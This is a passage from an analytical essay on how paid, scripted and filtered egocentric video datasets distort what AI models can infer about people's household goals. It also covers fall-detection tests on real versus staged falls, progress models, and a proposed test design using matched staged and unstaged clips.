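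Real work has an audience even without a camera. About 27 per cent of the HubEgo-100K hours show trades that people carry out in homes, sometimes a client's. A cleaner who scrubs behind a client's tap is showing what she thinks the client is paying for, though at home she may leave her own pans to soak. This footage is good evidence of a trade's standards. Only about 17 per cent of the hours, or roughly 1,760, come from ordinary household settings. Even there, the company named the task and paid for the recording, so someone may have cleaned the kitchen on Tuesday for the recording instead of waiting until Thursday.

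The table compares the three recent datasets with the two older ones.

| Source | What collectors asked for | Why the activity took place | Grounds for thinking people acted naturally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punamiya and colleagues | Set tasks in the laboratories; a wide range of tasks in the companies' recordings, with instructions to be decisive | For the recording | Light camera glasses in the laboratories |
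| Amirian and colleagues | A named task, without a script | The person's own work, though a company paid for the recording | People's own workplaces, tools and materials |
| *EgoLive* | Tasks in homes, shops and pharmacies | Mostly real services, according to the researchers | A light headset that leaves the hands free |
| Damen and colleagues | Every kitchen visit for three days | The person's own meals and chores | No script, and no labelling until afterwards |
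| Grauman and colleagues | Hours of wearing a camera | The person's own day, except in some social sessions | No script in most sessions, and long recordings |

The last column contains no measurements. Amirian and colleagues measure how varied their footage is in eight respects, including the numbers of contributors and phone models, but they don't measure how natural it is. A collector could easily measure at least the effect of the script by giving a random half of the participants detailed instructions and the other half only the name of the task. If the first group wiped under the toaster 60 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent, the script would have added about 1.25 to the log-odds of wiping there. This wouldn't measure the effect of the camera, because both groups would be wearing one.

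### Paying for the recording

Volunteers like those in EPIC-KITCHENS are hard to find in large numbers, so most big collections use paid contributors. In a pilot study for Charades, no worker took the job until Sigurdsson and colleagues offered $3 per video. They later cut the basic rate to about $1 by adding bonuses, including $5 for a first submission and a further payment with every fifteenth video. The bonus for every fifteenth video more than doubled the number of videos each worker made. On the busiest day, 72 people sent in 1,225 videos, or about 17 each. Someone acting out that many household scenes in a day probably wants mainly to finish them.

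Companies now supply much of this footage. Two industry partners contributed 94.5 per cent of the hours in EgoVerse, and Amirian and colleagues list a Build AI collection of more than 100,000 hours of manual work. Hub Labs plans a collection of the same size. By comparison, Ego4D totalled 3,670 hours in 2021. The terms on which companies pay people therefore affect a growing share of the video from which machines might learn what people want.

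A payment can give the woman a reason to make a recording without influencing how she behaves in it. If a company pays her by the hour to wear a camera and accepts whatever she records, she earns the same whether she scrubs the oven or ignores it, so the fee doesn't affect the difference in value between the two. If the company pays for each clean oven, the fee becomes part of that difference.

A minimum quantity can cause a similar problem. Suppose she agrees to record ten hours of housework a week, but her home needs only six. She has to fill the other four hours by washing clean plates or refolding towels. A researcher who treated all ten hours as her ordinary routine would overestimate the time she gives to housework by two-thirds, and would wrongly conclude that she likes washing clean plates. It would be better to pay her to wear the camera for a fixed period, with no minimum amount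 of housework.

### Acceptance rules

Most buyers check recordings before they use them, and many check before they pay. Suppose the fee is worth w to the woman, on the same scale as her other values, and that the buyer accepts a recording with probability q_A if she cleans thoroughly and q_B if she gives the counter a quick wipe. The acceptance rule then contributes to the audience term:

r = w × (q_A − q_B)

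In the earlier example, her private value v of a thorough clean over a quick wipe was −1. If the fee is worth 4 to her, and the buyer accepts 95 per cent of thorough cleans and 40 per cent of quick wipes, r is 4 × 0.55, or 2.2. Her total is then +1.2, so she cleans thoroughly about 77 per cent of the time instead of 27 per cent. This can happen without anyone telling her to clean thoroughly, as long as she learns from a few rejections what the buyer likes.

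The rule distorts the evidence a second time because rejected recordings don't reach the dataset. As with selective posting, this adds the logarithm of the ratio of the two acceptance rates, ln(0.95 / 0.40), or about 0.87, to the estimate. Thorough cleans make up 89 per cent of the accepted recordings, and an algorithm that ignores the rule estimates her private value at about +2.07. If the buyer paid for every recording and rejected nothing, the fee would add nothing to r, and the estimate would be −1 apart from any effect of the camera itself.

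Castañón and colleagues offered $5 for a task that took 15 to 20 minutes, which was good pay for Mechanical Turk, but found that many workers considered it risky. The researchers received about 50 videos in the first week, and the rate rose to hundreds a week after reviewers on workers' forums confirmed that they were acting in good faith. A worker whose video is rejected loses the fee and may also lose access to better-paid tasks, which are often open only to people who have had at least 95, 98 or 99 per cent of their past work approved. A rejected five-minute task lowers this rate as much as a rejected hour-long one. A worker with 99 approvals out of 100 who suffers one more rejection falls to 98 per cent, and needs 99 approvals in a row to get back to 99. Workers therefore have good reason to give a buyer exactly what the instructions seem to want.

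Buyers often want a performance that is easy to interpret. For Charades, other workers watched each video and had to pick its script out of several. An actor who wants to pass this test should choose movements that distinguish her script from the others, much as a teacher chooses movements that distinguish her goal. But the actor is only following a paragraph she was given, while a teacher normally has some stake in the goal she is conveying.

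In the larger part of EgoVerse, which came from companies, the collectors wanted each recording to show clear intent. They told people to keep their hands in view, use a consistent strategy for each part of a task and be decisive, "avoiding unnecessary hesitation or corrective motions". Yet Damen and colleagues valued hesitation, among other things, in unscripted footage. If the woman stands in front of the oven for ten seconds and then walks away, she has revealed that cleaning it was a close decision. If she followed the EgoVerse instructions, she would open the oven and start scrubbing, and the footage would show a clear intent that she didn't have.

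Filtering footage after it is recorded has similar effects, even when people behave naturally. Hub Labs uses automatic systems to keep only the stretches in which a person's hands are doing the named task. The systems drop recordings that mostly don't show hands and cut long stretches without hands from the rest. The company estimates that people in the remaining footage are on task 96.9 per cent of the time. It also evens out the hours devoted to different kinds of task, and Amirian and colleagues warn that each task's share of the footage doesn't reflect how often it occurs in the world. Researchers can't use such footage to measure how readily people give up on a job or how often they stop for tea.

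The HubEgo-100K catalogue gives the start and end of each clip within its original recording, so a researcher can see, for example, that eight minutes are missing between two clips. The public release doesn't include the removed footage, so the researcher can't see what happened in those minutes. A collector interested in goals should pay for the whole recording, keep all of it, and mark which parts a robotics team would reject and why. The team can then filter its own copy.

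### Performed footage for skills and for goals

Robotics teams filter video because doing so can improve a robot's performance. Amirian and colleagues describe an experiment in which Lin Long and colleagues trained a robot model on robot recordings and video from Ego4D. Compared with training on robot recordings alone, adding the raw video made the robot perform worse, while adding only the clips with a steady camera and visible hands, about a quarter of the hours, made it perform better. The differences were only one or two percentage points. Amirian and colleagues also cite a finding that 200 robot demonstrations from one experienced operator led to more success than 300 from six operators of varying skill. Consistency makes a movement easier to copy, but it also removes differences that might show what individual people prefer.

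Punamiya and colleagues trained three types of robot in several laboratories on a mix of robot and human recordings, then scored them on steps such as grasping an object, placing it and completing the task. Adding the human video improved scores by up to 30 per cent, both in familiar settings and with new objects and surroundings. One robot, however, got worse at packing groceries into a bag, possibly because its design had forced its operators to use different methods from the people in the videos.

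Neither eight hours of varied human video from many laboratories nor video that matched the robot's own task and surroundings brought a significant gain alone. But when the mixture included two hours of matched video, adding two hours of varied video helped the robots, and the benefit increased as the varied footage grew to eight hours. The researchers conclude that human data has to be aligned with the robot's learning objectives.

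In this conclusion, "objectives" means the tasks that engineers chose for the robot. The engineers had already decided that the cup should go on the saucer, so the people in the videos only had to show how to put it there. The result is good evidence that performed footage can teach a robot skills, but it doesn't test whether the same footage could teach a robot when somebody would want a cup on a saucer.

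Performance can also be a drawback when teaching skills. A robot that has only seen decisive movements has no examples of a person dropping the cloth, picking it up and carrying on, which happens often in real kitchens. Collectors could ask people to work at their normal pace and leave mistakes in, though the recordings would be harder to label. Adding a few hours of this footage might be enough to teach skills, but goals can't be inferred from any amount of performed footage because it doesn't show what the person would have done if nobody had asked her.

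Researchers can still learn something about goals in general from commissioned acting. When the writers for Charades described plausible scenes at home, they drew on their knowledge of why people do things. A model could learn from their scenes that people put groceries away after shopping, which is a reasonable first guess about an unfamiliar household. Treating that guess as a finding about the actor would be a mistake.

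### How long to record

Collectors who want varied footage have reason to record many people briefly. In the EgoVerse experiments, a model's predictions of people's movements kept improving as new scenes were added, even after extra footage from the same scenes had begun to help less. HubEgo-100K takes this approach, and its median contributor recorded only 21.3 minutes. Someone who wants to learn private goals needs to record fewer people for longer, because people tend to react less to an observer who stays and offers no opinion.

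The figures below are based on an illustrative assumption that the camera's effect on a person fades evenly to nothing over three hours. They show the average share of the original effect that remains during a recording of each length.

| Recorded time per person | Average effect remaining |
|---|---|
| 21 minutes, the HubEgo-100K median | 94% |
| 1.7 hours, the EPIC-KITCHENS average | 72% |
| 3.9 hours, the Ego4D average | 38% |
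| 10 hours | 15% |

Adding more people doesn't change these percentages. With a budget of 1,000 hours, a collector could record about 2,800 people for 21 minutes each, but almost all the footage would show people at their most self-conscious. Recording 100 people for ten hours each would give 700 hours of footage from after this effect had worn off. That plan would cover far fewer kitchens, so a robotics team would probably prefer the first. A collector serving both purposes could divide the budget between the two plans.

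The rate of fading in a home is unknown, so it is better to measure it than to discard a fixed number of hours. The HubEgo-100K release includes recording dates and contributor identifiers, and 2,824 people recorded an hour or more. A researcher could use these to check whether a person's work changes between early and late recordings, though the filters would hide some changes.

Long recordings also capture choices that short ones can't. A 30-second scene is too short for anyone to get bored. The clips in EgoLive run for one to three minutes and each follows a single continuous activity, so the person never has to choose between carrying on and doing something else. In a recording of a whole evening, the woman might clear the sink, begin on the oven, answer the phone and never go back, which would be evidence of how much she wanted to clean the oven. But even wearers left to themselves don't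 record everything. Grauman and colleagues note that batteries can't last all day, so their footage tends to come from the more active parts of the day. A quiet evening in which somebody ignored the housework is likely to be missing.

A camera is also harder to forget when people have to attend to it. Before each recording, the EPIC-KITCHENS volunteers checked the battery and used an app to make sure that their outstretched hands appeared in the middle of the picture. Those checks made sense for a study of hands. If participants agree, a study of goals could use a camera that somebody else sets up and that starts by itself, which would remind them less that they are being filmed.

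### Consent and hidden cameras

People need to know what they are agreeing to, but knowing may change what they do. Corona and colleagues sent participants a consent document in advance, explained how they would collect and release the data, showed them a sample of the licence and held small group discussions before anybody signed. This does little harm when the scenes are acted. But a woman who learns that footage of her evenings will be used to train household robots may start to clean the way she thinks a robot should. The collector can describe the purpose honestly without giving her a standard to meet, for instance by saying that the project needs untidy evenings as much as tidy ones.

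The right to remove footage also affects the evidence. Participants in Ego4D could review their video, redact parts of it and withdraw at any time. The woman might delete the evening when she ate supper over the sink. Deleting footage is a form of selection, like choosing what to post, but the collector can record how much she removed and when, which a researcher can't do for a public channel. If she agreed, she could also label each deletion with a broad category, such as "private conversation" or "untidy room". If most deletions were of untidy rooms, the researcher would know in which direction to correct for the missing footage.

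Hub Labs collected its data as a company rather than through an institutional human-subjects study. Amirian and colleagues report that each contributor agreed to let the recordings be used to train and evaluate AI and robotics systems. The licence allows anyone to use and adapt the footage for any purpose, including commercially, with no fixed end date. Contributors who understand this know that their potential audience is far larger than the company, though many may not think about it while they work.

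If the camera were hidden, the woman would not know she was being watched and so could not refuse. Researchers have sometimes accepted secret observation when it recorded little, as with the device that counted how often latrine doors were opened in Orissa. Video of a home is much more intrusive because it shows her body, her belongings and her visitors. Once a collector released it under an open licence, she could not effectively withdraw it even if she found out.

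Secret footage would still leave a person's reasons unclear, and the researcher couldn't ask about them without admitting to the filming. A researcher who films openly can ask, as Damen and colleagues did when they had volunteers describe each session.

A middle course is for people to consent to recording in general without knowing which moments matter. Corona and colleagues staged rare or threatening events during unscripted periods to film how onlookers would respond. Everybody had agreed to be filmed, but the onlookers had received no direction. In a home, the woman could agree to a month of recording, and the collector would then keep a few days chosen at random and delete the rest. She would still know about the camera, but she would have no particular evening to prepare for, and the collector could not favour the presentable ones.

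Her consent doesn't cover the people who live with her or visit. For them, a camera on her head may be close to a hidden one. Damen and colleagues asked volunteers to be alone in the kitchen, and Hub Labs cuts out children and other people's faces. These protections are reasonable, but they remove much of the evidence about why people do housework. She may be cooking for her daughter, for example, or leaving the pan to soak to avoid waking her. To collect footage of goals like these, the collector needs everybody in the household to agree to the recording, and should be especially careful about relying on a parent's agreement on behalf of a child.

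## Testing a learned goal against behaviour nobody staged

A model trained on performances may do well on new ones only because it has learned how people perform. Its developers can check this by testing it on unstaged behaviour. Engineers who build fall alarms for older people have run such tests for more than a decade, and the alarms have often scored much lower than in staged tests.

### Falling on purpose

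Capturing 100 real falls would take about 100,000 days of monitoring, according to *Evaluation of Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Algorithms on Real-World Falls* (Bagalà, Becker and colleagues, 2012). Developers had therefore mostly asked healthy volunteers wearing a motion sensor to fall, often onto mats or mattresses. Many reported that their algorithms detected every one of these falls.

Bagalà and colleagues tried 13 of these algorithms on 29 real falls, mostly by patients with a rare disease that impairs balance. On average the algorithms detected 57 per cent of the falls. One algorithm had detected every simulated fall with 0.6 false alarms a day, but it detected only 83 per cent of the real ones, with about five false alarms a day. Two others detected more of the real falls, but only because the researchers had set their alarm thresholds to suit those same falls, and they raised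 between 22 and 85 false alarms a day.

Someone who trips is trying to stay upright, so she may take a quick step or grab the table, and she may end up on her knees or against a wall. A volunteer who falls on request is trying to reach the mat without getting hurt, so he has no reason to do any of this. His fall is good evidence that he wanted to be on the floor, but the same inference would be wrong for a real fall. Several of the algorithms raised the alarm only once the person was lying down, and so missed patients who had landed on their knees or buttocks, or against a table or walker.

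The missing goal probably doesn't explain the whole drop. The patients were older and less healthy than the volunteers, and their sensors measured a narrower range of acceleration than those most developers had used. Better simulations may also help. *Validation of accuracy of SVM-based fall detection system* describes a detector trained on laboratory falls that copied the most common circumstances of older people's real falls. It detected 8 of 10 real falls and raised between one and four false alarms a day. With only ten falls, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44 to 97 per cent. Some of the improvement may also come from the detector's learning method, which was more advanced than the earlier algorithms.

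Few developers had tested fall detectors in real-world conditions. Broadley, Klenk and colleagues (2018) found only 22 articles that met the criteria for their review of real-world evaluations, *Methods for the Real-World Evaluation of Fall Detection Technology*. In *Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Using Machine Learning*, Palmerini, Klenk and colleagues (2020) analysed 143 real falls, the largest collection at the time, but noted that most studies still relied on simulated ones.

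### Falls on video

Video models have the same difficulty. *OmniFall* (Schneider, Marinov and colleagues, 2025) relabelled eight public datasets of staged falls and trained a separate video model on each of seven of them. It then tested each model on new clips from its own dataset and on videos of genuine accidents. The table gives F1 scores for three of the datasets. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a model finds most of the falls and raises few false alarms.

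| Training data | Staged falls | Genuine accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Le2i | 100 | 58.8 |
| CMDFall | 93.0 | 52.3 |
| Up-Fall | 72.9 | 16.9 |

Training on all eight datasets together raised the score on genuine accidents to 61.2. The models did even worse at recognising someone who had already fallen and was still on the ground, the task that matters most for sending help. The Le2i model's score on this task dropped from 97.7 to 33.1. Schneider and colleagues point out that actors get up immediately, so staged footage rarely shows people still on the ground after a fall.

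In tests, large general-purpose models with no further training often confused a fallen person with one who was lying down. The two can look almost the same, and the main difference is whether the person meant to be there.

The drop in scores can't be attributed to acting alone, because the staged clips came from a few indoor rooms with mostly fixed cameras, while the accident videos had moving cameras, clutter and many outdoor scenes. Nobody staged the accidents, but somebody was filming and probably expected something worth seeing. The videos are therefore a good test of whether a model recognises a real fall, but a poor sample of how people behave when they think they are alone.

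In *Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell*, Junca and Junca (2026) kept a thermal camera running in an occupied bedroom for eight days. Two detectors trained on staged laboratory falls had found nearly every fall by people they hadn't seen in training, but in the bedroom they raised 14.2 and 23.9 false alarms a day. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general-purpose model not trained for the task, raised none in 76 hours of ordinary life. The researchers, who work for a company developing a fall monitor, excluded one afternoon because they remembered testing the system then. Gemini's only fall alarm outside the staged sessions came that afternoon.

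With its original instructions, Gemini detected only 4 of the 9 staged falls that the bedroom camera could see. When the researchers removed a sentence telling it that a person who goes out of view has not fallen, it detected all 9, but it also reported falls when people deliberately lay down on the floor. Nobody fell by accident during the recordings, so the study gives evidence about false alarms but can't show how many accidental falls the system would miss.

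### Posed faces and scripted actions

Researchers who study emotion have a similar problem. Many of their older collections show actors or volunteers posing an expression on request. The label is certain in the sense that the researcher knows which expression he asked for. But posed expressions tend to be stronger and clearer than those in conversation, and software trained on them has generally done worse on spontaneous faces. With spontaneous footage, the expression is genuine but the label is uncertain, since the researcher has to ask the person what she felt or trust an observer's guess. Researchers testing inferred goals have the same choice between acted goals with certain labels and real goals with uncertain ones.

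Action recognition offers a comparison closer to housework. For NTU RGB+D, a widely used dataset from 2016, volunteers performed a list of actions in front of cameras in a laboratory. For Toyota Smarthome, from 2019, older people did their usual activities without a script in an apartment fitted with cameras. Models have generally scored lower on Smarthome, but acting isn't the only difference between the datasets. Smarthome requires finer distinctions, such as whether somebody is drinking from a cup or a can, and some of its activities are much rarer than others. Developers also usually train a separate model on each dataset, so the scores reflect how hard each dataset is, not how much accuracy a model loses when it is trained on one and tested on the other.

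### What developers test progress models on

Progress models have a related weakness, because their training labels mostly come from the order of frames in successful recordings. Liang and colleagues tested 27 models on robot videos and found that scores tend to follow elapsed time. They also compared the models with two rules that ignore the picture. The first rule, which reports how much time has passed, beat every model on a popular measure of progress that checks whether later frames of a successful recording score higher. The second, which always predicts that progress is rising, beat half of the specialised single-camera models at classifying whether progress was rising or falling, because nine in ten of the changes in the videos were rises.

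Setbacks are therefore a much better test. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the strongest models overall, detected only about a quarter of the setbacks when it saw each video in order, though about three-quarters of those it reported were real. None of the 27 models could report that the camera hadn't shown enough to judge.

One of them is *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from the one that tested the 27 models. Its developers wanted to use failed attempts as well as successes, but labels based on time don't work for failures, because progress may rise and fall before the attempt ends. They instead trained the model to judge which of two videos better carries out an instruction. Some pairs set a success against a failure, and others set the right task against a different one. They also played part of a successful video backwards to imitate a robot undoing its work.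 Every clip had eight frames, so the model couldn't use length as a clue. The training data contains more than a million recordings, mostly of robots but some of people in their kitchens. The developers report a relative improvement of 32 per cent over earlier models at distinguishing successful attempts from poor ones.

Training on failed attempts makes a model less dependent on polished demonstrations. But when a robot fails, the engineer who gave the instruction still knows its goal. If a woman stops halfway through wiping a counter, she may have failed, changed her mind, or finished all the wiping she wanted to do. A model trained to rank an unfinished wipe below a finished one would treat all three as failures.

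*Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) focuses on mistakes that happen during successful attempts. Its dataset, ReSTEP, contains 3,156 recordings of a robot handling parcels or scanning and storing medicine bottles, all ending in success. In 263 of them the robot makes a mistake, such as dropping an object, and the researchers mark the frames in which it happens. They argue that reversed video is a poor substitute for recordings of real mistakes, because it can show physically impossible events and doesn't capture how mistakes happen or how the robot recovers.

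Their own model, REMORA, had a smaller average error than SARM, an earlier model based on stages. On a scale from 0 to 1, REMORA's error was 0.011 for parcels and 0.033 for bottles, while SARM's was 0.018 and 0.035. However, SARM was slightly better at ranking moments in the bottle recordings by progress. The parcel test barely measures how the models handle mistakes, because only one of its 196 recordings contains one. Even across the whole dataset, the marked mistakes make up less than 2 per cent of the frames in which the robot is working on the task. A model could ignore every mistake and still have a small average error, so developers should report the error on those frames separately.

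ReSTEP is a better test than reversed video because nobody planned the mistakes in it. But for most of the recordings, people controlled the robots remotely to produce training data. The mistakes happened naturally during a performed task, so they can't show whether a model would understand somebody working for herself.

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of how well one progress or reward model infers people's goals from matched performed and unperformed footage. The 2026 surveys don't provide one either. Liang and colleagues compare 13 benchmarks on five properties, including whether failures arose naturally and whether labels mark lost progress, but not whether a person in a video was performing. Zhang and colleagues warn that different tests measure different things, and that a reward can improve a robot's behaviour without representing progress faithfully. A robot trained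 on vlogs might therefore clean kitchens well even if its reward misrepresented why people clean them. Wang and colleagues list controlled evaluation as an open challenge in their survey of egocentric video.

### A test with matched clips

Testing a learned goal against unstaged behaviour requires clips of people at home, recorded with their consent when they believed nobody would watch or long after they had got used to the camera. The researcher should collect these clips first, so that people don't learn what the study is about by acting for it. Some days later, each person acts out the same activities in the same room, with the same camera in the same place. The researcher can then pair each unstaged clip with its staged version and trim both to a similar length. None of these people should appear in the model's training data.

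The model then has to answer a question about aims. "What is she doing?" may get the answer "cleaning the kitchen" for both clips, and the test will miss any difference in her reasons. A better question offers several possible aims, such as getting the counter ready for breakfast, making the whole kitchen presentable, or clearing space to cook, along with "none of these" and "the clip doesn't show enough".

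The right answer for a staged clip is the aim the researcher asked the person to act out, while for an unstaged clip it is the aim she reports afterwards. The researcher should ask her the same evening and let her answer in her own words before showing her the list of possible aims. Neither she nor whoever matches her words to the list should know the model's answer.

Suppose the model is right on 90 of 100 staged clips and 65 of 100 unstaged ones. The gap is 25 percentage points, and its standard error is

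√(0.90 × 0.10 / 100 + 0.65 × 0.35 / 100) = 0.056

A 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 11 points, either side of the estimate, from about 14 to 36. Chance alone is therefore a poor explanation for the gap, though the size of the gap is uncertain.

The calculation treats every clip as independent. If the clips come from only 20 people, five of each kind per person, the model may do well on all of one person's clips and badly on all of another's. With a correlation of 0.2 between one person's clips of the same kind, the interval widens to about 10 to 40. Recording more people narrows the interval more than recording the same people more often.

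The researcher should also compare the results within each pair. The model might be right on both clips in 60 pairs, on only the staged clip in 30, on only the unstaged clip in 5, and on neither in 5, which gives the same totals of 90 staged and 65 unstaged clips. The researcher should watch the 30 pairs in which only the staged clip was right. If the model keeps answering "making the whole kitchen presentable" when people only wanted a clear space for breakfast, it has probably learned the aims of people who film themselves.

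The researcher should also compare a score of 65 with a baseline. If 60 of the 100 unstaged clips have the same aim, a rule that always gives that answer scores 60. The researcher should also run the model on whole days of ordinary footage and count how often it reports an aim that nobody had, just as fall-detection researchers count false alarms. A robot that acted on ten of these false reports a day would be a nuisance, even if it did well on selected clips.

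A reward function can also be tested without relying on what people report. In the earlier kitchen example, an algorithm trained on watched footage inferred a value of +1 for a thorough clean over a quick wipe, so it would predict about 22 thorough cleans in 30 unwatched evenings. The woman's true private value was −1, so she would do about 8. If the inferred value were right, a difference this large would almost never occur by chance, so one month of unwatched conduct from one household could expose an error of this size.

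### Other causes of a gap

If researchers use existing staged clips from a laboratory instead of recording new ones at home, the gap between staged and unstaged results will also include the effects of the room, the lighting and the camera, as it does in the fall videos. A third set of clips, acted out at home, separates those effects from the effect of staging. It also helps to give human viewers the same clips and the same question. The figures here are invented.

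| 100 clips of each kind | Model right | Human viewers right |
|---|---|---|
| Acted in a laboratory | 90 | 92 |
| Acted at home | 70 | 90 |
| Unstaged, at home | 65 | 80 |

Here the model loses 25 points in total, 20 of them when the acting moves into a home, where human viewers lose only 2. Most of the model's trouble is therefore with unfamiliar kitchens, and training on more varied homes might fix it. The other 5 points could come from the difference between acted and unstaged behaviour, but the interval for that loss runs from about −8 to +18, so there may be no such effect. Human viewers lose 10 points between acted and unstaged clips, which suggests that unstaged clips contain less evidence of what somebody wants.

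Misreporting can also produce a gap. Suppose the model identifies people's true aims 90 per cent of the time in both kinds of clip, but people misreport their aims in 28 per cent of the unstaged ones. If the model's mistakes never match the false reports, its measured score on the unstaged clips is 0.90 × 0.72, or about 65 per cent, and the whole 25-point gap comes from the labels.

Asking some people again a week later shows how stable their answers are, but someone can give the same flattering answer twice. What they do later is a better check, when it is available. If a woman says she left a pan to soak so that she could wash it before breakfast, the next morning's recording shows whether she did. One mismatch doesn't prove that she misreported her aim, since she may have overslept, but a long run of them would be good reason to doubt her answers.

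### When there is no gap

Similar scores on staged and unstaged clips are reassuring only if the test had enough clips to detect a difference. If the model is right on 85 of 100 staged clips and 83 of 100 unstaged ones, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −8 to +12 points, so a true gap of 10 points is still quite possible. Narrowing the interval to 5 points either side would take about 410 clips of each kind.

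The unstaged clips may also be less natural than the researcher hopes. Someone who is used to the camera may still tidy up for whoever will watch the recording, and the model could then do equally well on both sets of clips by learning the performance. The model can also pass the test when people misreport their goals. If someone falsely says she wanted a spotless kitchen because it sounds respectable, and the model gives the same answer because vloggers clean thoroughly, the test marks the model's answer correct.

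The researcher can guard against this by including some choices that an audience should affect, such as how thoroughly the woman cleans the counter, and some that it shouldn't, such as how she wrings out the cloth. If she cleans the counter just as thoroughly in the unstaged clips as in the staged ones, either an audience matters little to her or the unstaged clips had an audience too. To help tell which, the researcher could, with her agreement, install a sensor that records only how often the tap runs and collect a few weeks of counts before any camera arrives.
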